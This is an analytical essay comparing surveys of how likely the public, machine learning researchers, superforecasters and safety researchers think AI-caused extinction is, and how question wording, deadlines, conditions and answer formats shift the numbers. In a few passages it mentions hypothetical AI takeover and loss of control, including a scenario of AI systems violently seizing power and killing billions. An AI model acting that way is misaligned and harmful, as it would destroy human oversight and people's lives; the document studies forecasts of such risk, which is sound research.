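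The newest polls measure views on extinction less directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans in September 2026 worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. But people may be worried about harms far less severe than extinction, or may want AI to slow down only because they fear for their jobs.

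### How likely people call extinction

The most widely quoted figure, 53%, comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which polled 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely, which total 53% rather than 54% because of rounding. The other 47% chose not very likely or not likely at all.

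The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*. The remaining 15% or so presumably had no opinion.

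| Poll | Outcome and period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023, quoted by Rethink Priorities | Extinction caused by AI, no deadline | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction caused by AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction caused by AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
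| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity at some point | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026, reported by Jain | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First, September 2026, reported by The Blaze | AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |

The two polls from spring 2023 suggest that people's answers depend heavily on the time frame. YouGov set no deadline, so respondents could think of the very distant future, and 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the share was about 22% for the next 50 years and about 9% for the next ten. Rethink Priorities' label "moderately likely" may sound stronger than YouGov's "somewhat likely", but Rethink Priorities used the same labels for both periods, and the share was still more than twice as high for the longer one.

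Some respondents might have understated their fears to avoid seeming foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them what share of Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, while only 9% of respondents gave that answer themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their own view, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

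The format of the Yahoo/YouGov question probably raised its result. Most of the survey let respondents choose "not sure", and 13% did so on the question just before, but the results for the five predictions show no such option. A majority also called each of the five predictions likely, even though some of them are hard to reconcile. For instance, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Since these shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents called both likely. Many people were probably agreeing with each statement as it came up, although it is possible to imagine a future in which both come true.

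Politico's scale has a different problem, because "risk" depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how probable it is. Someone who put the chance of human extinction at 2% could reasonably call that a significant risk. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Interia describes the same 63% as seeing a serious threat, although 26 of the 63 percentage points come from people who chose "moderate".

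Only the 17% who answered "almost certain" in the Politico poll clearly gave extinction a high probability. The same share chose "very likely" in spring 2023, and 20% did in October 2025. The most worried Americans may have become more confident, since "almost certain" is a stronger claim than "very likely", or some people may pick the most alarming option whatever its label. The poll also began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when warnings about extinction were widespread in the news. Without an identical poll from August, nobody can tell how much the coverage affected the answers.

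Few people who think extinction is likely treat it as a political priority. In *The Argument*'s poll, 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not rank AI that high, and this group made up a quarter of all voters. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Another possibility is that many who called extinction "likely" did not mean the word as a forecaster would.

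### Why "53% say it is likely" is not a 53% probability

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of respondents called extinction likely, but each decided what probability counts as "likely". The same result could therefore come from groups with very different average estimates. Suppose 53 out of 100 people call extinction likely and mean a 30% chance, while the other 47 call it unlikely and mean 2%. Their average estimate is 0.53 × 30% + 0.47 × 2%, or about 17%. If the 53 mean 90% and the 47 mean 40%, the average is about 67%.

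Two polls from 2023 allow a rough guess at what Americans mean by "somewhat likely." In spring, 44% told YouGov that extinction was at least somewhat likely. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for percentages, and half of Americans gave more than 15%. If the people who said "likely" in spring were the same sort of people who gave the highest percentages in June, the least worried of them would have said only a little above 15%. The polls used different samples and time frames, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that "somewhat likely" can mean well below an even chance.

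The Yahoo/YouGov answers suggest the same thing. In that poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative. So at least 6% of respondents called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. Some may have been unsure about the overall effect. Others may have thought destruction was a real possibility but not the most probable result, which makes sense if they took "somewhat likely" to mean 20% or 30%.

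### What number people give

Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) of Rethink Priorities asked for an actual percentage on 2 and 3 June 2023. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and analysed answers from 2,407 of them. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with strong opinions about AI had no special reason to take part. Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to adjust the results for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state.

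By one estimate, the median US adult gave a 15% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people ruled extinction out.

The median American's estimate of 15% was far higher than those of the specialists and forecasters who answered similar questions at around the same time. It was five times the 3% from the XPT's AI experts, about 40 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and three times the 5% that machine learning researchers gave later that year, although the researchers' question was broader.

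Elsey and Moss warn that respondents may not have fully understood what their percentages implied, and that a different question format could have changed the answers. In their earlier April poll, which asked for answers in words rather than percentages and used shorter deadlines, an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

Other answers from April also make it hard to take the 15% literally. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change and asteroid impacts also ranked above AI. Someone who gave AI 15% and thought nuclear war more likely would have to put the total risk of extinction above 30%. The April question had no deadline, so some people may have been thinking of a nuclear war after 2100. Still, it seems doubtful that the median American puts the risk that high, and many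 people probably use "15%" to mean "possible, but I don't expect it".

The public's ranking is also nearly the reverse of the superforecasters'. Superforecasters gave AI a very low probability of causing extinction but considered it the most likely cause, while Americans seem to give it a high probability but consider several other dangers worse.

There is little evidence from outside the United States. The campaign group PauseAI lists a Public First poll in which people in the UK put the probability of extinction from AI at 9%. PauseAI does not say whether this is a mean or a median, or what period it covers, so a difference in either could explain the gap between 9% and the American figures.

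Politico's September 2026 polling covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 50.8% of people in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany see dangers in uncontrolled AI development. The American figure matches the 48% of Americans who, according to The Blaze, wanted to pause AI development, rather than the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The figures for the other countries therefore probably also measure support for a pause, which people may want for reasons unrelated to extinction.

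### What happens when the audience selects itself

People who attended Nate Soares's talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026 gave much higher estimates than the public has in any poll. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, roughly three times the public's 15%. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80% band, and the mean had risen by about six points to 56.9%. Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys.

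Unlike the question Elsey and Moss asked, this one included disempowerment, had no deadline, and was conditional on AI companies continuing "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Each difference should raise people's estimates, so the audience might have been less unusual than the numbers suggest.

At the event, the organisers also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other pollsters had used the same wording, which allows a fairer comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the audience agreed before Soares spoke. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did.

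The undergraduates and the audience, both at the same university, differed by more than 50 percentage points on an identically worded question. Some of that gap could reflect AI's rapid progress between 2024 and 2026, and some could also reflect the fact that only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the audience consisted mainly of people already inclined to agree with the book's title.

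### Where the public is less worried than the forecasters

The public sometimes gives lower estimates of AI disaster than specialists do. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public gave a 35% chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

Experts and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event happened at all, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. For superforecasters, that implies a probability of about 0.7 × 50% = 35% by 2035. Superforecasters therefore considered the event about as likely within nine years as the public did within 24.

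The table puts the two estimates side by side to show the contrast with extinction. They come from different surveys of different people, so the pattern is only rough.

| Group | Event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (2026) | AI-caused extinction by 2100 (2022 or 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 35% | 15% |
| Experts | 62% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 0.38% |

The public's estimate for a disaster that kills 50 people is only about twice its estimate for extinction. The ratio is about 20 for experts and more than 180 for superforecasters. A disaster that kills 50 people is far easier to cause than extinction, so the public's two estimates are suspiciously close, even allowing for the later deadline on extinction.

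One explanation is that people picture different events. Someone who associates dangerous AI with films about killer robots may not think of the cyberattacks and infrastructure failures that forecasters had in mind. They would then underestimate the probability of the smaller disaster, but their estimate for extinction would not necessarily be wrong.

Another explanation is that people who rarely use percentages avoid both ends of the scale. This habit would make their estimates too low for probable events and too high for improbable ones, which fits both columns of the table. If this habit is the main cause, the public's 15% estimate for extinction partly results from asking for a percentage, and the public may be less alarmed than that number suggests.

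## Did the groups answer the same question?

The five groups' main estimates range from 0.38% to 25%, but survey teams have rarely asked two of the groups the same question. The table shows what each figure refers to.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
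| Machine learning researchers (ESPAI) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | October 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts (XPT) | October 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Experts (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Experts (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
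| AI safety researchers (Summit) | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
| Frontier company staff | September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | None | No median; Evan Hubinger's own estimate is more than 10% |
| US public (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 15% |

Only the two XPT rows and the public's row have the same outcome, deadline and condition. Any other comparison between groups needs an adjustment, and some adjustments are larger than the gaps people want to explain.

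### Outcome

Changing the outcome can move an estimate further than changing the group. These figures all have a 2050 deadline:

| Event by 2050 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP, 2026) | 70% | 62% |
| Catastrophe (XPT, 2022) | 0.73% | 5% |
| Extinction (XPT, 2022) | 0.03% | 1.1% |

The superforecasters' figure falls by a factor of more than 2,000 from the top row to the bottom, and the experts' by a factor of about 56. The change in respondents between 2022 and 2026 can't account for differences this large. Superforecasters are also more worried than experts in the first row but less worried in the other two, so the order of the groups depends on the outcome.

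A low threshold for catastrophe also explains why the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave most types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years. LEAP's experts gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even assuming rapid AI progress.

The XPT provides a rough way to convert catastrophe estimates into extinction estimates. Its AI experts' extinction estimate for 2100 was a quarter of their catastrophe estimate, and the superforecasters' was 18% of theirs. If LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is as likely to end in extinction as the XPT's AI experts did, their 2% and 10% become about 0.5% and 2.5%. That would put them below the XPT's AI experts in both scenarios.

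The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's own estimates show a similar drop, from about 14% for a lesser disaster by 2070 to 5% for an existential catastrophe by the same date. Hadshar lists the steps behind the first figure. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power, 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% that some systems will then seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage. Each step assumes the ones before it, so multiplying them (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65) gives about 14%.

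Disempowerment is harder to adjust for, because AI Impacts includes it and FRI does not. Josh Rosenberg of FRI, posting as Jhrosenberg, wrote that his team first wanted a definition close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived or when that potential was gone. Their follow-up to the XPT therefore covered extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

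This was a reasonable choice for a forecasting question, which eventually needs a clear answer, but it excludes much of what worries safety researchers. One of them, to whom Rosenberg was replying, had described a future in which AI systems violently take over, kill perhaps billions of people and keep nearly all resources, while the survivors live comfortably on a tiny share. That would plainly count as permanent and severe disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey, but it would not count as extinction in the XPT, even if the survivors had no say over their future.

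### Deadline

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years, while the machine learning researchers' 10% covers the whole future. The simplest way to put them on the same footing is to assume that every decade carries the same risk. If that risk is p, the chance of surviving n decades is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of extinction is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

About 7.4 decades remain until the end of 2100. Each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones, so a 10% risk per decade gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. Conversely, a 10% risk by 2100 is equivalent to about 1.4% per decade.

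Most people who give such estimates expect the risk to change over time. Most think that AI cannot kill everyone until much more capable systems exist, so the risk starts low. Many also think the risk will be highest when those systems first appear. If people survive that period, they will presumably have learned to control the systems or decided not to build them, and the risk should fall.

The XPT medians show both patterns. The differences between the estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 give a rough average annual risk for each period between those dates.

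| Period | Superforecasters, risk per year | AI experts, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.00001% | 0.0025% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.0015% | 0.054% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.007% | 0.038% |

The experts expect the yearly risk to rise about twentyfold after 2030 and then fall slightly after 2050. The superforecasters expect it to still be rising in the second half of the century. Assuming a constant yearly risk would misrepresent both groups' forecasts, and it would probably also exaggerate Hubinger's estimate for 2100 if he thinks the next ten years are the critical ones.

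We can convert some estimates without assuming anything about the rate. Extinction by 2100 is at least as likely as extinction within ten years, so Hubinger's estimate for 2100 must also be more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving's 50% had no time limit, so his estimate for 2100 can't be higher than that. So Hubinger is more worried than the median XPT expert, but we can't tell whether he is more worried than Irving.

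The deadline seems to matter far more to superforecasters than to machine learning researchers. In the 2023 ESPAI survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 5% with a 100-year limit and with no limit. In the XPT's follow-up survey, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' median but barely changed the experts'. Superforecasters would therefore probably have given a noticeably higher figure for an open-ended question like ESPAI's than they gave for the XPT's deadline of 2100.

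In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration asked the same 22 people two questions with different outcomes and deadlines. The first was about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried participants' was 20%, nearly 170 times as high. The second covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median for that question was 30% and the worried participants' was 40%.

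The result shows that a sceptic with a tiny estimate for 2100 may expect AI to go badly wrong eventually. But the two sides still disagree about this century, which matters most for decisions now, and many participants emphasised that they weren't confident about events so far in the future. FRI also lengthened the period and broadened the outcome at the same time, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes.

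### Condition

LEAP's two catastrophe estimates depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. To combine them, suppose there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and that progress is otherwise slow. The overall estimate is then

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

The simple calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario, for which FRI's summary gives no catastrophe median. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts gave slow progress a 28% chance. With 25% for rapid progress, that leaves 47% for moderate. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall estimate is between 4% and 7.8%. The simple calculation gives the lowest value in that range because it treats moderate progress as no more dangerous than slow progress.

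A commenter objected that the 28% had been misreported as the chance that events would unfold as the slow-progress scenario described, when it was the chance that this scenario would match reality best out of the three. FRI agreed to correct this. The commenter's reading suits a weighted average better, because one of the three scenarios must match best, so the weights cover every possibility. The remaining problem is that experts may have imagined the scenarios exactly as written when they estimated the risk of catastrophe.

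Medians also don't have to combine in this way. Imagine three experts who all give rapid progress a 25% chance:

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| C | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 3% |

Weighting the medians gives 4%, but the median of the experts' own overall estimates is 3%. The error could be larger in a real survey, where the experts also disagree about how likely each scenario is.

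Small changes to a condition can also change the estimates. In the survey after the XPT, FRI asked participants to assume either AGI by 2070 or "transformative AI" by then, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above any previous year's. Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 6% under the first assumption and 3% under the second. The superforecasters' median was 1% under both.

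Other conditions concern how people respond to the danger. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers by Carlier and colleagues, the median risk rose from about 10% to about 25% when respondents had to assume no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. The Harvard event's organisers set a milder condition, that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that this may have raised the audience's estimates, although nobody has measured by how much.

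Marcus Williams's reported 70% is an extreme case because it assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be as low as 14% (0.2 × 70%) if he thinks there is a 20% chance that neither will happen, but would be at least 63% if he thinks the chance is 90%. Without knowing how likely he thinks that condition is, we can't place his estimate in the table.

### Cause

People disagree about which disasters count as caused by AI. Disputed cases include a terrorist group using an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone, a faulty automated warning system starting a nuclear war, and two countries going to war over who will build superintelligence first.

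The general AI Impacts question, about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, is broad enough to cover all three cases. The loss-of-control version clearly excludes the terrorists, because their AI system does exactly what they want. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which probably excludes the war over superintelligence. The Summit's organisers didn't mention AI in their question, so it covers all three cases as well as disasters unrelated to AI.

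Respondents do consider misuse. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 73% of machine learning researchers thought substantial or extreme concern was justified about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. But researchers' estimates don't consistently reflect the cause named in the question, since the version of the extinction question limited to loss of control had a higher median that year than the broader version.

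The XPT makes it possible to estimate how much a broad reading of "cause" could matter. The superforecasters gave separate forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. As the most generous case, count every nuclear or engineered-pathogen disaster as AI's doing:

| Superforecasters, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
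| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Sum | 6.9% | 0.46% |

The catastrophe estimate more than triples, but the extinction estimate hardly changes, because superforecasters thought wars and pandemics would very probably leave survivors. The sum is only approximate. When FRI asked superforecasters directly about extinction from any cause, their median was 1%. Even 1% is well below the machine learning researchers' figure, so different ideas of what counts as AI can't explain most of the gap.

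Including causes other than AI makes more of a difference to the Summit's 25%. Assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of catastrophe this century to AI. Applying that share to the Summit's median gives about 17% for AI alone. Safety researchers would probably attribute a larger share to AI, so the Summit's figure for AI alone is likely to be between 17% and 25%.

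### Date

The estimates in the first table span almost four years. FRI closed the XPT a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Rethink Priorities polled the public three months after the release of GPT-4. The Summit's organisers and Hubinger had seen several more generations of models.

AI has changed a great deal in that time. In autumn 2023, machine learning researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts, "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites. Whatever mathematicians decide about those manuscripts, someone estimating AI risk today has a different picture of the technology than someone who did so in 2022.

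Extinction estimates have changed less than one might expect. The machine learning researchers' median on the general question was 5% both before and after ChatGPT, then rose to 10% by December 2024. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, nine of whom were superforecasters, worked through April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 appeared. Their median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, but FRI had selected them for their scepticism, so they may have been less likely to change their estimates than other superforecasters.

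Comparing one group's newest figure with another's old one exaggerates their disagreement. The machine learning researchers' 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the researchers' median in 2022, the year of the XPT, was 5%, about 13 times the superforecasters' figure. Half of the usual ratio therefore comes from using figures two years apart.

### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparison is between the XPT's two groups, who forecast the same event at the same time and under the same rules. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', and question wording cannot explain any of that gap. It is also reasonable to compare the public's 15% with both groups' forecasts, since Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI by 2100 too, only eight months later, although how people gave their answers is a separate problem.

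Machine learning researchers can be cautiously compared with AI safety researchers, since both answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The Summit's question also covered other causes, which raises its median, but had a deadline of 2100, which lowers it. The Summit survey also took place 14 months later. Even the adjusted figure of about 17% is well above the machine learning researchers' 10%, so safety researchers are very probably more worried.

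Combining LEAP's scenarios gives an expert estimate of catastrophe risk that can be compared with the XPT's. It is between 4% and 7.8%, lower than the XPT experts' 12%, but it depends on an assumed chance of rapid progress. Neither estimate can be compared with the machine learning researchers' 10% for disempowerment, because disempowerment and catastrophe can each happen without the other.

Public statements by company leaders and staff can't be used to compare groups, because each speaker decided which event, period and conditions their estimate covered.

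The most common comparison, between machine learning researchers and superforecasters, is one of the less fair ones. The best starting point is the 5% that researchers gave in 2023 for the next 100 years. If the yearly risk is constant, that means about 3.9% by 2100, but the figure would be closer to 5% if researchers expect the danger sooner. The main unknown is how much of the 5% is for extinction itself.

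| Researchers' figure | Estimate | Ratio to superforecasters' 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| General question, 2024 | 10% | 26 |
| 100-year question, 2023 | 5% | 13 |
| Scaled to 2100 at a constant rate | 3.9% | 10 |
| If half of that is extinction | 1.9% | 5 |
| If a quarter is extinction | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| If a tenth is extinction | 0.39% | 1 |

If machine learning researchers think that only one in ten of these disasters would kill everyone, their estimate of extinction risk matches the superforecasters'. AI Impacts has some evidence that the share is low, but one in ten would be very low. The safety researchers who commented on the Summit results thought that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction, and machine learning researchers may think much the same. If the share is between a quarter and a half, their estimate is about two and a half to five times the superforecasters',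 which is still a real disagreement but much smaller than the headline ratio of 26.

When the XPT's experts and superforecasters both forecast extinction alone, the experts' estimates were still far higher, which is a reason not to expect a complete match. But those experts were a small and unusual group, so they are a poor guide to what machine learning researchers would say. Nobody appears to have asked a broad group of superforecasters the AI Impacts question, or a large sample of machine learning researchers the XPT question. Either survey would replace the guesses in the last three rows with data.

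## How much does the answer format change the number?

The answer format can change a survey's result even when the event and deadline stay the same. FRI once got medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million from the same sample of people by changing the answer format and adding examples of rare events. Those medians differ by a factor of 600,000, while the highest group median (25%, from safety researchers) is only about 66 times the lowest (0.38%, from superforecasters).

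### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Most people rarely have to think about chances below 1%, so they have little feeling for the difference between 1% and one in a million. As an example, Karger recalls in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked if that meant zero, she answered "Maybe like 15%". A forecaster would find 15% alarming, whereas Khan seems to have meant that the danger was real but not very likely.

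Asking for a percentage also encourages round answers. A whole number is quicker to write than 0.03%, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. In the American survey that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%. Some people who gave that answer could have meant one in a hundred and others one in a million. Higher estimates also seem to be rounded, since almost no machine learning researchers in 2023 chose a number between 5% and 10%.

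Asking people about extinction may also raise their estimates of its probability. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight when a question makes them think about it.

People seem to overrate small chances even when they have money at stake. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) studied Kalshi, an American market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Buyers of cheap contracts, which are bets on unlikely events, lost money on average. This fits the pattern, though some buyers may simply enjoy a long shot, as they do with lottery tickets.

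### Percentages and odds

FRI's comparison used 912 college graduates from Prolific, the website Elsey and Moss used for their poll. The graduates first gave percentages for the same extinction risks as the XPT's participants. FRI then asked them again, this time to fill in the X in "1 in X", and showed them about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

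| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Neither AI figure seems to be a considered belief. An estimate of 1 in 30 million makes AI extinction a hundred times less likely than a given person dying from lightning. Someone would need very good evidence to be that sure about a technology that does not exist yet, and few members of the public can have such evidence.

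The Forecasting Research Institute also changed the answer format and the examples beside it at the same time. A commenter on its announcement suspected that the examples caused most of the change in estimates, since many of them were extremely improbable. He suggested testing this by showing some people rare events written as percentages, and others odds beside fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Another commenter thought that the odds format alone would lower estimates, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections.

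A later test supports the first explanation, at least partly. Karger says that when FRI removed the least likely examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as possible" without having a number in mind. Being asked twice could also have affected the answers, if people took it as a hint that their first answer was too high.

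Examples can make estimates more accurate, though. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was finding some formats more accurate than others for rare events, but it had forecasts from only a few hundred people by then.

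When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If odds lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

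### Whether researchers who say 5% mean less

The same doubt applies to machine learning researchers. Those who answer 5% may mean "unlikely but possible" and would accept 0.01% just as readily. AI Impacts gives four arguments against this objection in its FAQ.

Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for numbers far below 1%, but replacing them would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean. This is a good reply to the claim that researchers are rounding, but a weaker one to the claim that they use numbers as loosely as words, as Khan seems to have done with 15%.

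AI Impacts also argues that even if 5% meant less than 1%, many researchers answered 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to write tiny numbers. This argument supports the mean better than the median. In 2023, only 47% of respondents to the general question answered 10% or more. If the other 53% really meant almost zero, the true median would be almost zero too, but the mean would still be at least 0.47 × 10% = 4.7%.

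In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, including 26% who gave at least 25%. Even if every answer below 10% had meant zero, the median would still have been 10%, though only just, and the mean would have been at least 0.26 × 25% + 0.25 × 10% = 9%. The average researcher's estimate could be below 1% only if people who wrote 25% or 50% were also exaggerating many times over.

The third argument is that FRI's result is extreme and, as far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has repeated it. Even if someone did, the lower numbers would not necessarily be more reliable. Some people simply chose the lowest example, which supports this caution.

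Finally, AI Impacts argues that if 5% were a beginner's mistake, people who had thought about the subject for longer would correct it. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher estimates. But people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it, so this comparison can't show whether further thought changed their estimates.

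AI Impacts had test respondents explain their reasoning aloud as they took the survey, to find questions that people misunderstood. It also points out that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But all four asked for percentages, so we can't tell from them whether respondents would give different estimates if they had to answer in odds.

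### Critics of the questions

Some AI researchers object more broadly to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster, and that some made respondents assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. That assumption is part of the question about long-run outcomes but not the three extinction questions, so it can't explain the medians for those three.

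Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. A more specific question would not necessarily produce lower estimates. In ESPAI, the loss-of-control version had a higher median than the general one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn of a similar inconsistency, in which people give an event a lower probability than the total of the probabilities they give to the separate ways it could happen. Describing how an outcome could happen can make it seem more likely, although describing a long chain of necessary steps can make it seem less likely.

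Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and they don't have to justify their numbers in the survey. He is very probably right, but the effect of more careful thought may be modest. In the XPT, where participants had to explain their forecasts, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% at the first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger puts little weight on the drop among experts, because many of them had left the study and the news may have influenced those who stayed. He adds that nobody knows whether thinking hard about a very rare event produces a better forecast than a quick guess.

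### Two dates for nearly the same event

Wording affects people's answers even when they have technical training. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

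| ESPAI wave | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These are the median dates by which two randomly chosen sets of researchers in each wave gave each event a 50% chance of happening. One possible explanation for the gap is that "every task" sounds like an abstract measure of ability, while "every occupation" makes people picture judges, nurses and plumbers losing their jobs. Some researchers may then have considered whether society would allow that, although both questions were about what machines could do.

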